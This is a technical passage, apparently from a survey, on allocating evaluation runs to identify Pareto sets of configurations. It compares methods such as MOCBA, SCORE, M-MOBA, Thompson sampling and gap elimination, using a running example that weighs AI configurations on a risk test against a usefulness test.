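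*Sampling Laws for Multi-Objective Simulation Optimization on Finite Sets* (Feldman, 2017) proposed another shortcut for more than three measures. The shortcut redefines false inclusion using a weighted combination of the measures, which simplifies the calculation but changes the error being controlled.

In 2018, Li, Liu and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the decay rate and chose shares to maximize the lower bound. They proposed three new versions of MOCBA, which simplify this calculation to different degrees.

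### How the allocations compared

For two measures, Feldman and Hunter calculated the average decay rate of each allocation on ten random problems of each size, using the true means. As a percentage of the best possible rate, the results were:

| Designs | SCORE | MOCBA | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 100 | 87% | 19% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2% | 1% |

MOCBA's figures look very poor, probably because its formulas can give a design no runs, which makes the decay rate zero. In practice, however, every design gets some initial runs, and each design's share changes from round to round.

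Feldman and Hunter also ran the procedures sequentially, with unknown means, 10,000 times on each test problem. SCORE, MOCBA, the exact optimal allocation and a myopic procedure misclassified similar percentages of designs, despite a large difference in decay rate. MOCBA was particularly good at preventing false exclusions but less good at preventing false inclusions.

Applegate and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for three measures. In their results below, the first row is for a single problem from Li and colleagues, and the other rows give medians over ten random problems. MOCBA# and MOCBA+ are two of Li and colleagues' versions.

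| Designs (in the Pareto set) | MO-SCORE | iMO-SCORE | MOCBA# | MOCBA+ | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| 10 (5) | 97% | 73% | 98% | 77% | 41% |
| 250 (31) | 99% | 75% | too slow | 26% | 1% |
| 500 (10) | 98% | 99% | too slow | 17% | 0.5% |

The percentages in the last two rows are relative to the best allocation under the phantom approximation, because the exact best allocation was impractical to compute. With 10 designs, MOCBA# did slightly better than MO-SCORE, but it took nearly six minutes to calculate the shares, while MO-SCORE took 0.03 seconds. Equal shares did well with three designs but badly with hundreds, because most of those designs need few runs.

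In sequential tests, the differences were again small. In the 25-design test described earlier, the revised MOCBA, called MOCBA+, came between MOCBA and the two SCORE methods. Its result is less precise because Applegate and colleagues had time for only 1,000 repetitions, compared with 10,000 for the others. On a problem with 500 designs and four measures, iMO-SCORE did slightly better than MOCBA, mainly because it made fewer false exclusions. The initial 15 runs of each design used half of the largest budget.

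The phantom methods become slow when many designs are in the Pareto set. With five measures and 2,000 designs, a typical Pareto set had 356 members and 5,618 phantoms. One update of the shares took 13.5 minutes with iMO-SCORE and less than two minutes with MOCBA. This is a minor problem with two measures, where the number of phantoms is always one more than the size of the Pareto set.

### Learning the shares from the runs

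Like MOCBA, these methods have to estimate the shares from the runs so far. Feldman and Hunter's algorithm draws each new batch of designs at random, using the estimated shares as probabilities.

The actual shares may settle at the optimal ones while the error probability falls much more slowly than the theory promises. Wu and Zhou (2018), in *Analyzing and Provably Improving Fixed Budget Ranking and Selection Algorithms*, proved this for OCBA with a single measure and normal observations. If each of K candidates gets N₀ initial runs, and N₀ stays fixed as the total budget T grows, then

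P(wrong choice) ≥ c × T^(−(K−1)(N₀−1))

for some positive constant c. This is a power of T, which eventually exceeds any falling exponential.

This happens because OCBA, like MOCBA, relies on early estimates. If every candidate but one happens to have initial observations that are almost identical to each other, OCBA estimates tiny variances for those candidates and allocates the rest of the budget to the remaining one, which may not be the best.

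For normal observations, this problem does little harm in practice. With six candidates and five initial runs each, the bound falls like T^(−20), so equal allocation may overtake OCBA only when both methods' error probabilities are already negligible. The problem is more serious for success-or-failure tests, because the estimated variance can be zero. Suppose an evaluator wants the most useful configuration in the running example and starts with five runs of each. C has a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. If it does, its estimated variance is zero, so the plain OCBA formula gives it no more runs and it keeps its perfect score. Unless E also started with five successes, the evaluator would then choose C over E however large the budget was.

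Wu and Zhou restore exponential decay by making the initial sample a fixed fraction of the budget. A minimum share for each configuration works similarly. The algorithms of Feldman and Hunter and of Applegate and colleagues both include one, but they set it to one part in 100 million in their experiments. Applegate and colleagues note that it never triggered an extra run on the 25-design problem, so their good results there did not depend on it.

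Wu and Zhou also found that drawing the next candidate at random lowers the decay rate, because chance can leave a candidate with too few runs. The loss is large only when the gaps are wide compared with the noise, so it would be negligible for C and D.

Wu and Zhou show that, with only two candidates, equal allocation always achieves at least half the best possible decay rate. For the risk comparison between C and D alone, it achieves 99.8% of the best rate because C and D have such similar variances.

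Large-deviations methods usually handle unknown variances by substituting an estimate. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (Du, Ryzhov and Gao, 2025) instead treats both the mean and the variance of each candidate as uncertain, again for a single measure and normal observations. In the usual theory, the probability of misjudging a mean by a distance x falls exponentially with the number of samples, at a rate proportional to x²/σ². With an unknown variance, the rate is proportional to log(1 + x²/σ²), which grows much more slowly with x. Large errors in the mean are more plausible in this case because the variance might also be larger than it seemed.

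The rate at which the error probability falls can jump as the sampling shares change, so standard optimization methods fail. Du and colleagues derive new conditions for the best shares and give a sequential procedure that learns them without tuning or a forced minimum share.

The logarithm lowers the decay rate by 31% for an error of one standard deviation, but by only about 0.06% for an error of 0.01 in C's risk rate. Unknown variance therefore hardly matters for close configurations on noisy tests. On a success-or-failure test, the variance isn't a separate unknown, because the success rate determines it. The correction matters more for continuous scores, such as time or cost per task, when the gaps between configurations are wide.

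### Small budgets

The decay rate describes behavior as the budget grows without limit and ignores constant factors. The next table shows the expected number of misclassified configurations in the running example, under the normal approximation. "Best shares" are the shares calculated above from the true rates.

| Total pairs of runs | Equal shares | Best shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.59 | about 0.9 |
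| 2,400 | 0.31 | about 0.4 |
| 4,800 | 0.14 | about 0.10 |

The "best" shares are worse than equal ones until the budget is well above 2,400 pairs, even though the evaluator knows the true rates. At 1,200 pairs, they give A only about 35 pairs and E 30. B then looks safer than A in about 15% of evaluations, and C looks more useful than E equally often. Equal shares make misclassifying D more likely but the other errors much rarer. At 2,400 pairs, the division from the previous section (800 each for C and D, 200 for each of the others) is better than both, with an expected 0.21 errors.

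The decay rate depends only on the most likely mistake, so it doesn't reflect how many other mistakes are nearly as likely. Ten dominated configurations as close to the frontier as D would create about ten times the risk of a false inclusion, but if each received the same share of samples as D, the decay rate would be the same as with one.

In *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024) restore the missing factors for a single measure. They sum the error probabilities for all rivals, rather than keeping only the smallest rate, and multiply each exponential by a correction. For normal observations, the first correction is 1 / (x√(2π)), where x is the gap in standard errors.

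With 3,200 runs each, the probability that D looks safer than C is 0.0053. The exponential alone gives 0.038, and the corrected version gives 0.0059. The corrected version is much less accurate with 200 runs each, when the gap is only 0.64 standard errors. It gives 0.51 when the true probability is 0.26, and adding the next term in the series makes the estimate negative.

Shi and colleagues use their formula to calculate shares that change with the budget. In tests on small artificial problems, these shares did better than traditional methods. Shi and colleagues also give a separate version for very small budgets, where extra runs can sometimes lower the probability of choosing the best candidate.

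## Choosing the next run by its expected effect on the Pareto set

Decay rates describe how procedures perform with very large budgets. Another family of procedures uses the current scores to choose the small batch of runs most likely to change the estimated Pareto set. A batch that leaves the set unchanged has no value under this approach, because the evaluator would have given the same answer without it. Branke and Zhang call their version myopic multi-objective budget allocation (M-MOBA), where "myopic" means that it considers only the next batch.

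### How M-MOBA picks a configuration

Suppose a configuration has had n runs of a test, with average x̄ and estimated variance σ² per run. After τ more runs the average will have moved, and M-MOBA needs to know how far it is likely to go. Branke and Zhang predict the new average with a Student distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. It is centred on x̄, and its squared width is

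σ²τ / ( n(n + τ) )

This allows for both the noise in the new runs and the remaining doubt about the true rate.

For each configuration, M-MOBA then holds the other configurations' scores fixed and finds the region where that configuration's scores could land without changing the observed Pareto set. The batch goes to the configuration whose scores are most likely to land outside their region.

Take D after 200 runs of each test, with observed rates equal to the true ones. The set remains A, B, C and E unless D's new scores satisfy one of these conditions:

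| D's new risk | Usefulness D needs to join the set |
|---|---|
| below 0.02 | any |
| 0.02 to 0.06 | above 0.50 |
| 0.06 to 0.10 | above 0.62 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | above 0.70 |
| above 0.25 | above 0.78 |

The corners of this staircase are the phantoms from the previous section. D has a risk of 0.12 and a usefulness of 0.66. With 100 more pairs of runs, its risk score has a 6.6% chance of falling below 0.10 and its usefulness score a 1.9% chance of rising above 0.70. Altogether, D has about an 8% chance of joining the Pareto set.

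C's region is a rectangle because C must keep dominating D without starting to dominate B or E. C's risk must stay between 0.06 and 0.12, and its usefulness between 0.66 and 0.78. C has about a 7% chance of leaving the rectangle after 100 more pairs. The other four configurations each have less than a 0.01% chance of changing the set. D has the highest chance, so it gets the batch. If D's averages then stayed the same, its chance would drop to about 2% and C would get the next batch.

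### Valuing a change by its size

M-MOBA treats all changes to the set as equally important. Branke, Zhang and Tao (2016), in *Multiobjective Ranking and Selection Based on Hypervolume*, propose minimising the difference in hypervolume instead, which is the area-based measure defined earlier. As Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues describe it, this variant picks the configuration whose next runs should change the observed area most. If P is the current frontier and Q the frontier after the new runs, the change is

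area(P) + area(Q) − 2 × (area that both cover)

The next table compares the two variants for 100 more pairs of runs. The last two columns give the expected change in area for two choices of reference point.

| Configuration | Chance of changing the set | Area, reference (1, 0) | Area, reference (0.30, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 0.01% | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| B | under 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
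| C | 7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| D | 8% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |
| E | under 0.01% | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| F | under 0.01% | under 0.0001 | under 0.0001 |

With the reference point at a risk of 1 and a usefulness of 0, the hypervolume variant selects E for the next run because a change in E's usefulness score would shift so much of the frontier. It does so even though E is almost certainly in the Pareto set. A run on D has almost no expected effect on the hypervolume, because D would barely extend the frontier even if it joined the set.

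The hypervolume variant suits an evaluator who wants to report how much usefulness is available at each level of risk. It suits a safety evaluator less well if the reference point is far beyond any acceptable risk, because the budget then goes towards measuring how useful the riskiest option is. Moving the reference point to a risk of 0.30 and a usefulness of 0.40 makes C the first choice for the next run. The original M-MOBA is better for an evaluator who needs an accurate list of the configurations in the Pareto set.

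### How M-MOBA performed

Branke and Zhang tested M-MOBA on two problems from a textbook, running each 1,000 times. On the smaller problem, with three designs and a budget of 500 samples, M-MOBA found the exact Pareto set more often than equal allocation and about as often as MOCBA.

The larger problem had 16 designs, seven of them in the Pareto set, and a budget of 4,000 samples. M-MOBA did well at first but stopped improving after about 1,000 samples. By then, each design's probability of changing the set with one more sample was so small that the computer could not distinguish between them, and the program gave every further sample to the first design on the list. Branke and Zhang then calculated the probabilities as if the next batch had ten samples, while still taking one at a time, and switched to equal allocation whenever all the probabilities were zero.

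The modified version kept improving. It matched MOCBA at small budgets and beat a simplified version of MOCBA throughout. At larger budgets it fell slightly behind MOCBA, but Zhang's later rerun reversed this result.

### The objection to looking one step ahead

Twenty runs may be too few to change the Pareto set even when a hundred could. By M-MOBA's formula, 20 more pairs for D would change the set with probability 0.2%, compared with 8% for 100 pairs. Five times as many runs are therefore about 40 times as likely to change the set, so a procedure that values each small batch separately will underestimate the value of a larger one.

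Success-or-failure tests make the problem worse. After 200 runs, D has 24 successes on the risk test and 132 on the usefulness test. Even if the next 20 runs all failed the risk test and all passed the usefulness test, D's risk would be 24/220, or 0.109, still above C's, and its usefulness would rise only to 0.691. The true probability of a change is therefore zero, and the 0.2% comes from treating the scores as continuous. D needs a batch of at least 27 pairs to have any chance of joining the set. More precise arithmetic would not help here, though it would have fixed the stall in Branke and Zhang's experiment.

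The simplest solution is to calculate the expected effect of a larger hypothetical batch of runs, as Branke and Zhang did. Their batch of ten would be too small for D, but a batch of 100 would work. An evaluator can still add the real runs a few at a time.

M-MOBA also uses the probabilities only to rank the configurations, so undervaluing every batch does no harm if the order stays the same. The order could be wrong when runs on two configurations are worth more together. For example, 50 more pairs for each of C and D would have about a 10% chance of changing the set, compared with 8% for 100 pairs on D alone. M-MOBA never evaluates this split, but it comes close to it by alternating between the two.

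The bias is larger in the long run. When n is much larger than τ, the squared width of the predictive distribution is close to σ²τ/n². Balancing the probabilities then allocates runs to dominated configurations in proportion to σ/δ, where δ is the gap that noise would have to overcome. But the best allocation for a large budget is roughly proportional to σ²/δ². In the example, D would get about 2.7 times as many runs as F, compared with 7.3 times under the SCORE rule. Increasing the imaginary batch in proportion to n would remove this difference.

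Branke and Zhang designed M-MOBA for small budgets, so they accept that MOCBA may do better at large ones. Zhang's rerun did not show M-MOBA falling behind, so this may happen only at budgets larger than most evaluators have.

### An anytime algorithm that samples from beliefs

In June 2026, Saerens and colleagues published an algorithm that does not calculate the value of the next run at all. Top-Two Pareto Front Thompson Sampling (TTPFTS) chooses runs at random, guided by what the evaluator currently believes about each configuration:

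1. For every configuration, draw one plausible pair of true rates from the current belief.
2. Find the Pareto set of these drawn values, called the first front.
3. With probability ρ, run a randomly chosen member of the first front.
4. Otherwise, remove the first front, find the Pareto set of what is left (the second front), and run a randomly chosen member of that.
5. Update the belief and report the configurations whose average believed rates are undominated.

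It is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it gives an answer after every run and needs no preset budget. Saerens and colleagues call it the first anytime algorithm for this problem, although M-MOBA's rule for choosing runs doesn't depend on the total budget either.

In the running example, once the beliefs are precise, the first front is A, B, C and E and the second is D alone. With ρ = 0.5, D would get about half the runs and A, B, C and E an eighth each, while F's share would keep shrinking. D's share is good, but C's is well below the 41% it gets in the best allocation. The chance of D looking safer than C would fall at about half the best possible rate, slightly faster than with equal shares.

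Saerens and colleagues tested TTPFTS on eight artificial problems, with between 5 and 200 candidates. Seven had two measures and one had ten. Budgets ranged from 2,544 to 685,036 samples, depending on the problem's difficulty, and each experiment had 100 repetitions. They compared TTPFTS with equal allocation, two methods that eliminate candidates in stages under a fixed budget, and APE, which is designed to stop at a stated confidence. They replaced APE's stopping rule with a budget and made it estimate the noise from the data, as TTPFTS does.

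TTPFTS beat equal allocation and one of the elimination methods on Jaccard overlap in all eight problems, and was competitive with the other two methods. Its clearest win was on the problem with 200 candidates. Its answers improved smoothly, while those of the elimination methods could get worse with a slightly different budget. Values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 worked well. However, TTPFTS was slower than the elimination methods to find the exact set when there were ten measures. The experiments did not include MOCBA or M-MOBA, so they don't show whether random sampling is better than calculating the effect of the next batch.

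The theoretical guarantees are also weaker than the experimental results. Saerens and colleagues prove an exponential bound on the probability of misclassification only when there are two candidates or when every candidate is in the Pareto set. For problems with three or more candidates, some of them dominated, they prove only that this probability falls at least as fast as a negative power of the number of samples.

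An evaluator using an anytime algorithm still has to decide when to stop. Saerens and colleagues suggest watching the average overlap between the beliefs about first-front and second-front candidates, which ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical beliefs). On six of the eight problems, the overlap fell reliably as accuracy rose. On a problem with one best candidate and several progressively closer rivals, the overlap could be low while the answer was still wrong.

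The average overlap can hide one close pair. In the running example, after 800 runs of each test, the overlap between C and D is about 0.32, but the average over D's comparisons with A, B, C and E is only 0.08. Adding more Pareto configurations far from D would lower the average without making D's status clearer. The largest single overlap would be a better warning of a close pair. Neither figure guarantees a particular probability of error, unlike the posterior-sampling method in the section on stated confidence.

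TTPFTS did best in the molecule search described earlier. The library contains every product of a three-part chemical reaction, so a separate copy of the algorithm chose each of the three ingredients. Its average Jaccard overlap over 100 runs passed 0.8 within about 30,000 steps. A leading machine-learning method, MolPAL, peaked at 0.28, and random search found none of the right molecules. But each molecule's score was exact, so the experiment tested how well the methods search a huge list more than how well they handle noisy measurements.

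### Learning from similar configurations

The molecule search was efficient partly because each result also gave information about other molecules with the same ingredients. M-MOBA and MOCBA learn about a configuration only from its own runs. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues use stochastic kriging, a statistical model that also learns from similar candidates. It describes each candidate by numerical settings and treats its true score as a point on a smooth random surface. The covariance between the true scores of candidates i and h is

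v² exp( −Σ ((xᵢ − xₕ) / l)² )

The sum covers all the settings, x is a setting's value, and v² is the overall variance of the surface. The parameter l controls how quickly the similarity fades and can differ between settings. The model estimates v and l from the data. Its prediction for a candidate combines that candidate's own average with those of its neighbours, giving noisy averages less weight.

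Suppose a developer compares two nearby thresholds for a safety filter. The model, fitted to data from other thresholds, estimates that risk varies around 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the risks at thresholds this close have a correlation of 0.95. If both true risks are near 0.10, 200 runs at each threshold with the model give estimates about as precise as 350 runs at each without it.

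But the looser threshold may let through a class of attacks that the stricter one blocks. Suppose the true risks are 0.04 and 0.12, and the observed rates after 200 runs on each match them. The model would predict 0.057 and 0.077, shrinking the gap from eight percentage points to two. The looser threshold would look much safer than it is, even though the observed rates differ by three standard errors. After 2,000 runs on each, the predictions would be 0.045 and 0.107, because the model gives a candidate's own results more weight as they accumulate.

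The method has some protection against this. It gives each candidate two scores. The first is how much the observed hypervolume would change if the model's prediction replaced the candidate's average. The second is the distance between the prediction and the average, plus the prediction's uncertainty. The next runs go to candidates that are undominated on these two scores. In the filter example, the distance is larger for the looser setting, which favours running it again. An evaluator can also compare the predictions with the raw scores before discarding anything.

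On three artificial problems with 100 candidates each, the method identified the Pareto set much faster than MOCBA or equal allocation. Much of the gain came from better estimates rather than better allocation. When Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues used the model's predictions only to choose the final set, MOCBA and equal allocation also improved greatly but still did worse than the new method. MOCBA performed badly when it also used the predictions to allocate runs.

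The method also did better on a supply-chain problem from a chemical company, especially when demand was very uncertain. None of the methods eliminated all the errors there, because several candidates were nearly tied. An optional step that sets aside apparently inferior candidates in each round saved computing time, but its stricter version reduced accuracy when the noise was high because it sometimes set aside true members of the Pareto set.

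The supply-chain problem had 15 numerical settings, which Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues consider close to the limit for this kind of model. Filter thresholds and temperatures fit the method because they are numerical. Two system prompts or training methods have no obvious numerical distance between them, so the evaluator would have to choose a distance measure, and the predictions would depend on that choice.

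## Eliminating configurations under a fixed budget

M-MOBA and TTPFTS choose runs one at a time, and the evaluator can stop them at any point. Elimination methods need a budget that is fixed in advance. They first test every configuration equally, then decide the easy cases and use the rest of the budget on the hard ones.

These methods come from the bandit literature, which includes best-arm identification. A bandit problem has K arms, and each pull of an arm produces a noisy value for every measure. Here an arm is a configuration, and a pull is a pair of runs, one on each test. After T pulls, the evaluator names the Pareto set. Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2024), in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, present their algorithms as the first for this task with a fixed budget, although MOCBA had addressed it in 2004. They do add a new kind of guarantee. Unlike a decay rate, their upper bound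 on the probability of misclassification holds for finite budgets. (Guarantees for procedures that decide for themselves when to stop are the subject of the next section.)

### The classification gap

The classification gap measures how hard it is to tell whether a configuration belongs in the Pareto set. It starts from the margin by which a rival j dominates a configuration i:

margin(i, j) = min( rᵢ − rⱼ, uⱼ − uᵢ )

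As before, r is the true risk rate and u is the true usefulness rate. The margin is positive only if j is better on both tests.

A dominated configuration's gap is the largest margin by which any rival dominates it. C dominates D by 0.02 on risk and 0.04 on usefulness, so D's gap is 0.02. C, D and E dominate F by margins of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.05, so F's gap is 0.06. F would have to improve by more than 0.06 on both tests for none of the three to dominate it.

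For a Pareto configuration i, the gap is the smallest of these values:

- for every other Pareto configuration j, the smaller of −margin(i, j) and −margin(j, i)
- for every dominated configuration j, gap(j) + max(0, −margin(j, i))

The first line measures how close either of two Pareto configurations is to dominating the other. C would dominate B if C improved by 0.04 on both tests, and this is C's smallest value against any other Pareto configuration. The second line covers the configurations that i helps to classify. C already dominates D, so the added term is zero and the value is D's own gap, 0.02, which is also C's gap.

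| Configuration | Closest Pareto rival | Closest dominated rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 (B) | 0.18 (D) | 0.04 |
| B | 0.04 (A and C) | 0.06 (D) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.04 (B) | 0.02 (D) | 0.02 |
| D | dominated by C | | 0.02 |
| E | 0.08 (C) | 0.06 (F) | 0.06 |
| F | dominated by C, D and E | | 0.06 |

C is the only configuration that dominates D, so it has to stay in testing for as long as D does. If the evaluator classified C first and stopped comparing it with the others, no remaining configuration would dominate D, and D would wrongly enter the Pareto set. This is true even though C would be as easy to classify as A or B if it were compared only with the other Pareto members.

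The definition can be overcautious. E's gap is 0.06 because E dominates F, even though C would still dominate F if E were gone.

### Empirical Gap Elimination

Kone and colleagues turn the gaps into a procedure called Empirical Gap Elimination (EGE). All configurations start as active, and each round works as follows:

1. Give every active configuration the same number of new runs, and keep the earlier results.
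2. Calculate the gaps of the active configurations from their observed scores.
3. Settle the configuration with the largest gap. It goes into the estimated Pareto set if no active configuration appears to dominate it, and otherwise it is out.
4. Repeat until one configuration is left, which goes into the set.

If configurations tie in step 3, one that appears dominated is eliminated first. This rule matters because the definition itself can produce ties. As long as C appears to dominate D, C's estimated gap can't be larger than D's, so D is eliminated before C even if they tie.

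The version called EGE-SR, for "successive rejects", settles one configuration per round. By the end of round r, each active configuration has had

(T − K) / ( L × (K + 1 − r) ) pulls, rounded up

where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or 1.95 for six configurations. With a budget of 2,400 pairs of runs, and observed rates equal to the true ones, the procedure would go like this:

| Round | Pairs so far for each active configuration | Settled |
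|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | F out |
| 2 | 246 | E in |
| 3 | 307 | A in (tied with B) |
| 4 | 410 | B in |
| 5 | 614 | D out, then C in |

EGE-SH (SH stands for "sequential halving") divides the budget equally between rounds and settles about half of the active configurations in each round. With 2,400 pairs split over three rounds, it settles F, E and either A or B after 133 pairs each, the other of A and B after 399, and D after 799.

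Equal allocation would give every configuration 400 pairs, and C would fail to dominate D with probability 0.27. That probability falls to 0.19 with the 614 pairs of EGE-SR and to 0.14 with the 799 pairs of EGE-SH, provided that C and D both reach the last round.

The drawback is that EGE-SH decides on half the configurations after only 133 pairs each, and neither version revisits a decision. The order of elimination gives some protection against mistakes, because a configuration that looks dominated through bad luck usually does so by a small margin. Its estimated gap is therefore small, and it stays in testing.

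### The error bound

The bounds depend on a complexity term, H₂. It is the largest value of i / Δ₍ᵢ₎², where Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest gap. In the example, the two smallest gaps give 1/0.02² = 2,500 and 2/0.02² = 5,000, and the others all give less, so H₂ is 5,000.

With p configurations in the Pareto set and d measures, the probability of misclassification is at most

EGE-SR: 2(K − 1)² p d × exp( −(T − K) / (144 σ² H₂ L) )

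EGE-SH: 2(K − 1) R p d × exp( −T / (288 σ² H₂ R) )

R, the number of rounds in EGE-SH, is log₂K rounded up. σ² describes the noise in one observation and is at most 1/4 for success-or-failure tests.

For equal allocation, the matching bound has K / Δ₍₁₎² in its exponent, as if every configuration were as hard to classify as the hardest one. A smaller value is better:

| | Six configurations | With 94 easy ones added |
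|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation: K / Δ₍₁₎² | 15,000 | 250,000 |
| EGE-SR: H₂ × L | 9,750 | 23,400 |
| EGE-SH: H₂ × 2R | 30,000 | 70,000 |

C dominates each of the 94 extra configurations in the last column by at least 0.20 on both tests. Adding them leaves H₂ unchanged, so elimination has a large advantage on a long list with many poor candidates. On the list of six, the bound for EGE-SH is weaker than the one for equal allocation, more because of how the bound is proved than because of how the procedure performs.

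The bounds are far too loose for choosing a budget. In the running example, the EGE-SR bound falls to 5% only at about 3.2 million pairs of runs, while the actual error of equal allocation falls to 5% at about 9,000.

They are more useful for showing what makes a problem hard. Kone and colleagues also prove that, for certain families of problems, every algorithm has an error probability of at least ¼ exp(−2T / (σ²H)) on some member of the family, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over all configurations. H is at least H₂ and at most log(2K) times H₂, so on such problems no method can improve on EGE's exponent by more than a constant factor times about log K.

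### Tests on simulated problems

Kone and colleagues compared the two versions against equal allocation on six simulated problems, with 4,000 repetitions each. One used results from a trial of Covid-19 boosters, with 20 vaccine combinations and three measures of immune response. Another used 206 hardware designs for sorting data, measured on size and speed. The other four were artificial, with 10 to 200 candidates.

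Both versions made far fewer errors than equal allocation on all six problems, and neither was consistently better. A third method, APE-FB, was competitive when tuned with the true value of H, which an evaluator would not know. A version that estimated H during testing failed badly.

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025) extend elimination to candidates with known features in *Bandit Pareto Set Identification in a Multi-Output Linear Model*. They assume that each true score is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights that are the same for every candidate, so a run on one candidate helps estimate the scores of all the others. With h features, the complexity term depends on only the h smallest gaps, however many candidates there are.

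This method's error probability was up to 0.5 lower than EGE-SH's on 259 designs for on-chip networks, each described by four features. An evaluator could use model, prompt and temperature as features. But a weighted sum of these features can't represent a safety prompt that works on one model and fails on another unless the evaluator adds a feature for that combination of prompt and model.

### Costs that differ between configurations

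EGE counts runs, but one configuration may write ten times as many tokens as another. Xue and colleagues adapted EGE-SR to a budget in money or tokens and called the result CoPSI. It assumes that the cost of one run of each configuration is known and fixed, and it scales costs so that none is above 1. In each round, it brings every active configuration up to

B / (L′ × C) runs, rounded down

where B is the budget and C is the cost of running every active configuration once. L′ depends on the lowest cost λ and equals 1 + 1/(1 + λ) + 1/(1 + 2λ) + …, with K terms in all. CoPSI then settles the configuration with the largest estimated gap, as EGE-SR does. The error bound has the same form as before, with the costs built into the complexity term.

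Suppose a pair of runs uses 1 unit of the budget for E or F and 0.2 for any other configuration, and the budget is 1,120 units. Equal allocation would give each configuration 400 pairs. If CoPSI settles the configurations in the same order as before, it stops sampling F after 94 pairs and E after 147, while C and D get 662 each.

That comes to only 660 units. The rule can leave much of the budget unused because L′ is large enough to keep total use within the budget in every case. The remaining 460 units would cover another 1,150 pairs for each of C and D.

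Costs affect how many runs CoPSI makes in each round, but not which configuration it settles. Every active configuration gets the same number of runs, however much its runs cost. If two configurations have similar noise, the evaluator could measure the difference between them more precisely for the same money by running the cheaper one more often. A later section covers the separate problem of costs that differ between the risk test and the usefulness test.

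### CoPSI on language models

CoPSI is the adaptive method that beat equal allocation in the test of 14 language-model configurations described earlier. The test measured accuracy and latency (response time) on mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Xue and colleagues recorded every configuration's answers to 1,000 questions and reused them across experiments. They set aside 200 questions to estimate costs and drew simulated runs at random from the other 800, replaying the selection process 500 times at each budget. In the table, PSI-SR is an elimination method that ignores costs.

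| Probability of a wrong Pareto set, largest budget | CoPSI | PSI-SR | Equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.026 |
| PIQA | 0.148 | 0.164 | 0.270 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from elimination. On GSM8K, CoPSI was wrong in two replays and PSI-SR in three, which is no evidence of a difference. Token use varied little, from about 95 to 152 tokens per question on PIQA and less on GSM8K, so the experiment was a weak test of whether accounting for token use helps.

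Equal allocation was competitive with CoPSI at the smallest budgets, but neither method was very useful on GSM8K at those budgets, with error probabilities of 0.614 for CoPSI and 0.662 for equal allocation.

The largest budget averaged about 5,000 runs per configuration, drawn from 800 recorded answers. If those answers define the true scores, an evaluator could have used each one once and found the exact Pareto set with less than a sixth of that budget. The experiment therefore fairly simulates sampling from a very large pool of questions, but it doesn't show that the method would save runs on a benchmark of 800 questions.

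The models were also old and weak, including GPT-2 and several with seven billion parameters. Across the full lists, accuracy ranged from 1% to 17% on GSM8K and from 46% to 57% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%.

On the full lists (108 configurations for GSM8K and 132 for PIQA), where ties ruled out exact identification, Xue and colleagues used F1 to score the overlap between the estimated and true sets, with 1 meaning a perfect match. At 200 runs per configuration, CoPSI scored 0.727 on GSM8K and 0.486 on PIQA, compared with 0.677 and 0.409 for equal allocation. PSI-SR scored almost the same as CoPSI. Elimination was moderately more accurate than equal allocation on these realistic lists, but its estimated sets still contained many errors.

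### Choosing prompts for summaries

In *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (May 2026), Li, Shi and colleagues used much smaller budgets, averaging 3, 5, 8 or 10 runs per prompt. They compared 30, 50 or 100 prompts for summarising news articles, using two datasets (XSum and CNN/DailyMail) and two small models (Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B). They scored each summary on brevity and on ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. They repeated each experiment 20 times.

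The experiments tested EGE and a variant in which a small neural network predicts each prompt's scores from a numerical representation of its text. The table gives the average hypervolume of the prompts selected from 100 candidates.

| | Runs per prompt | Equal allocation | EGE | EGE with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, Gemma | 3 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.114 |
| | 10 | 0.113 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| XSum, Llama 3 | 3 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.151 |
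| | 10 | 0.152 | 0.157 | 0.161 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Gemma | 3 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| | 10 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama 3 | 3 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.163 |
| | 10 | 0.163 | 0.175 | 0.172 |

With 8 or 10 runs per prompt, elimination recovered about 90% of the hypervolume of the true Pareto set, while equal allocation recovered about 80% to 85%. Across the list sizes and budgets, plain EGE beat equal allocation in 43 of 48 comparisons. The five exceptions were all on CNN/DailyMail, and the differences were small.

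Two of them were at three runs per prompt with 100 prompts, where elimination has very little data. The EGE-SR schedule would settle 58 of the 100 prompts on a single run each. The network helped most here because it shares information between similar prompts. With 50 prompts, plain EGE did better than the network version in 12 of 16 comparisons.

Hypervolume doesn't penalise false inclusions, so these results don't show how accurate the lists of selected prompts were.

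Li and colleagues also looked for the prompt with the best ROUGE score among those that met a brevity limit. With 100 prompts and enough runs, elimination reached more than 80% of the best possible score in one setting and more than 90% in another, while equal allocation reached 20% to 50%. On CNN/DailyMail with Gemma, both approaches did badly with 100 prompts. The scoring allowed a prompt to miss the limit by 10%, which an evaluator might not accept for a safety limit.

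### Elimination with a risk test

These experiments on language models measured accuracy, speed, brevity and overlap with a reference text. None measured a dangerous capability. Li and colleagues mention safety as a possible constraint but tested only brevity.

Their budgets would be far too small for a risk test with low success rates. After ten runs each, configuration A has an 82% chance of recording no successes, B 54% and C 35%. Several configurations would often tie at zero, and the procedure would have to choose between some of them on usefulness scores alone.

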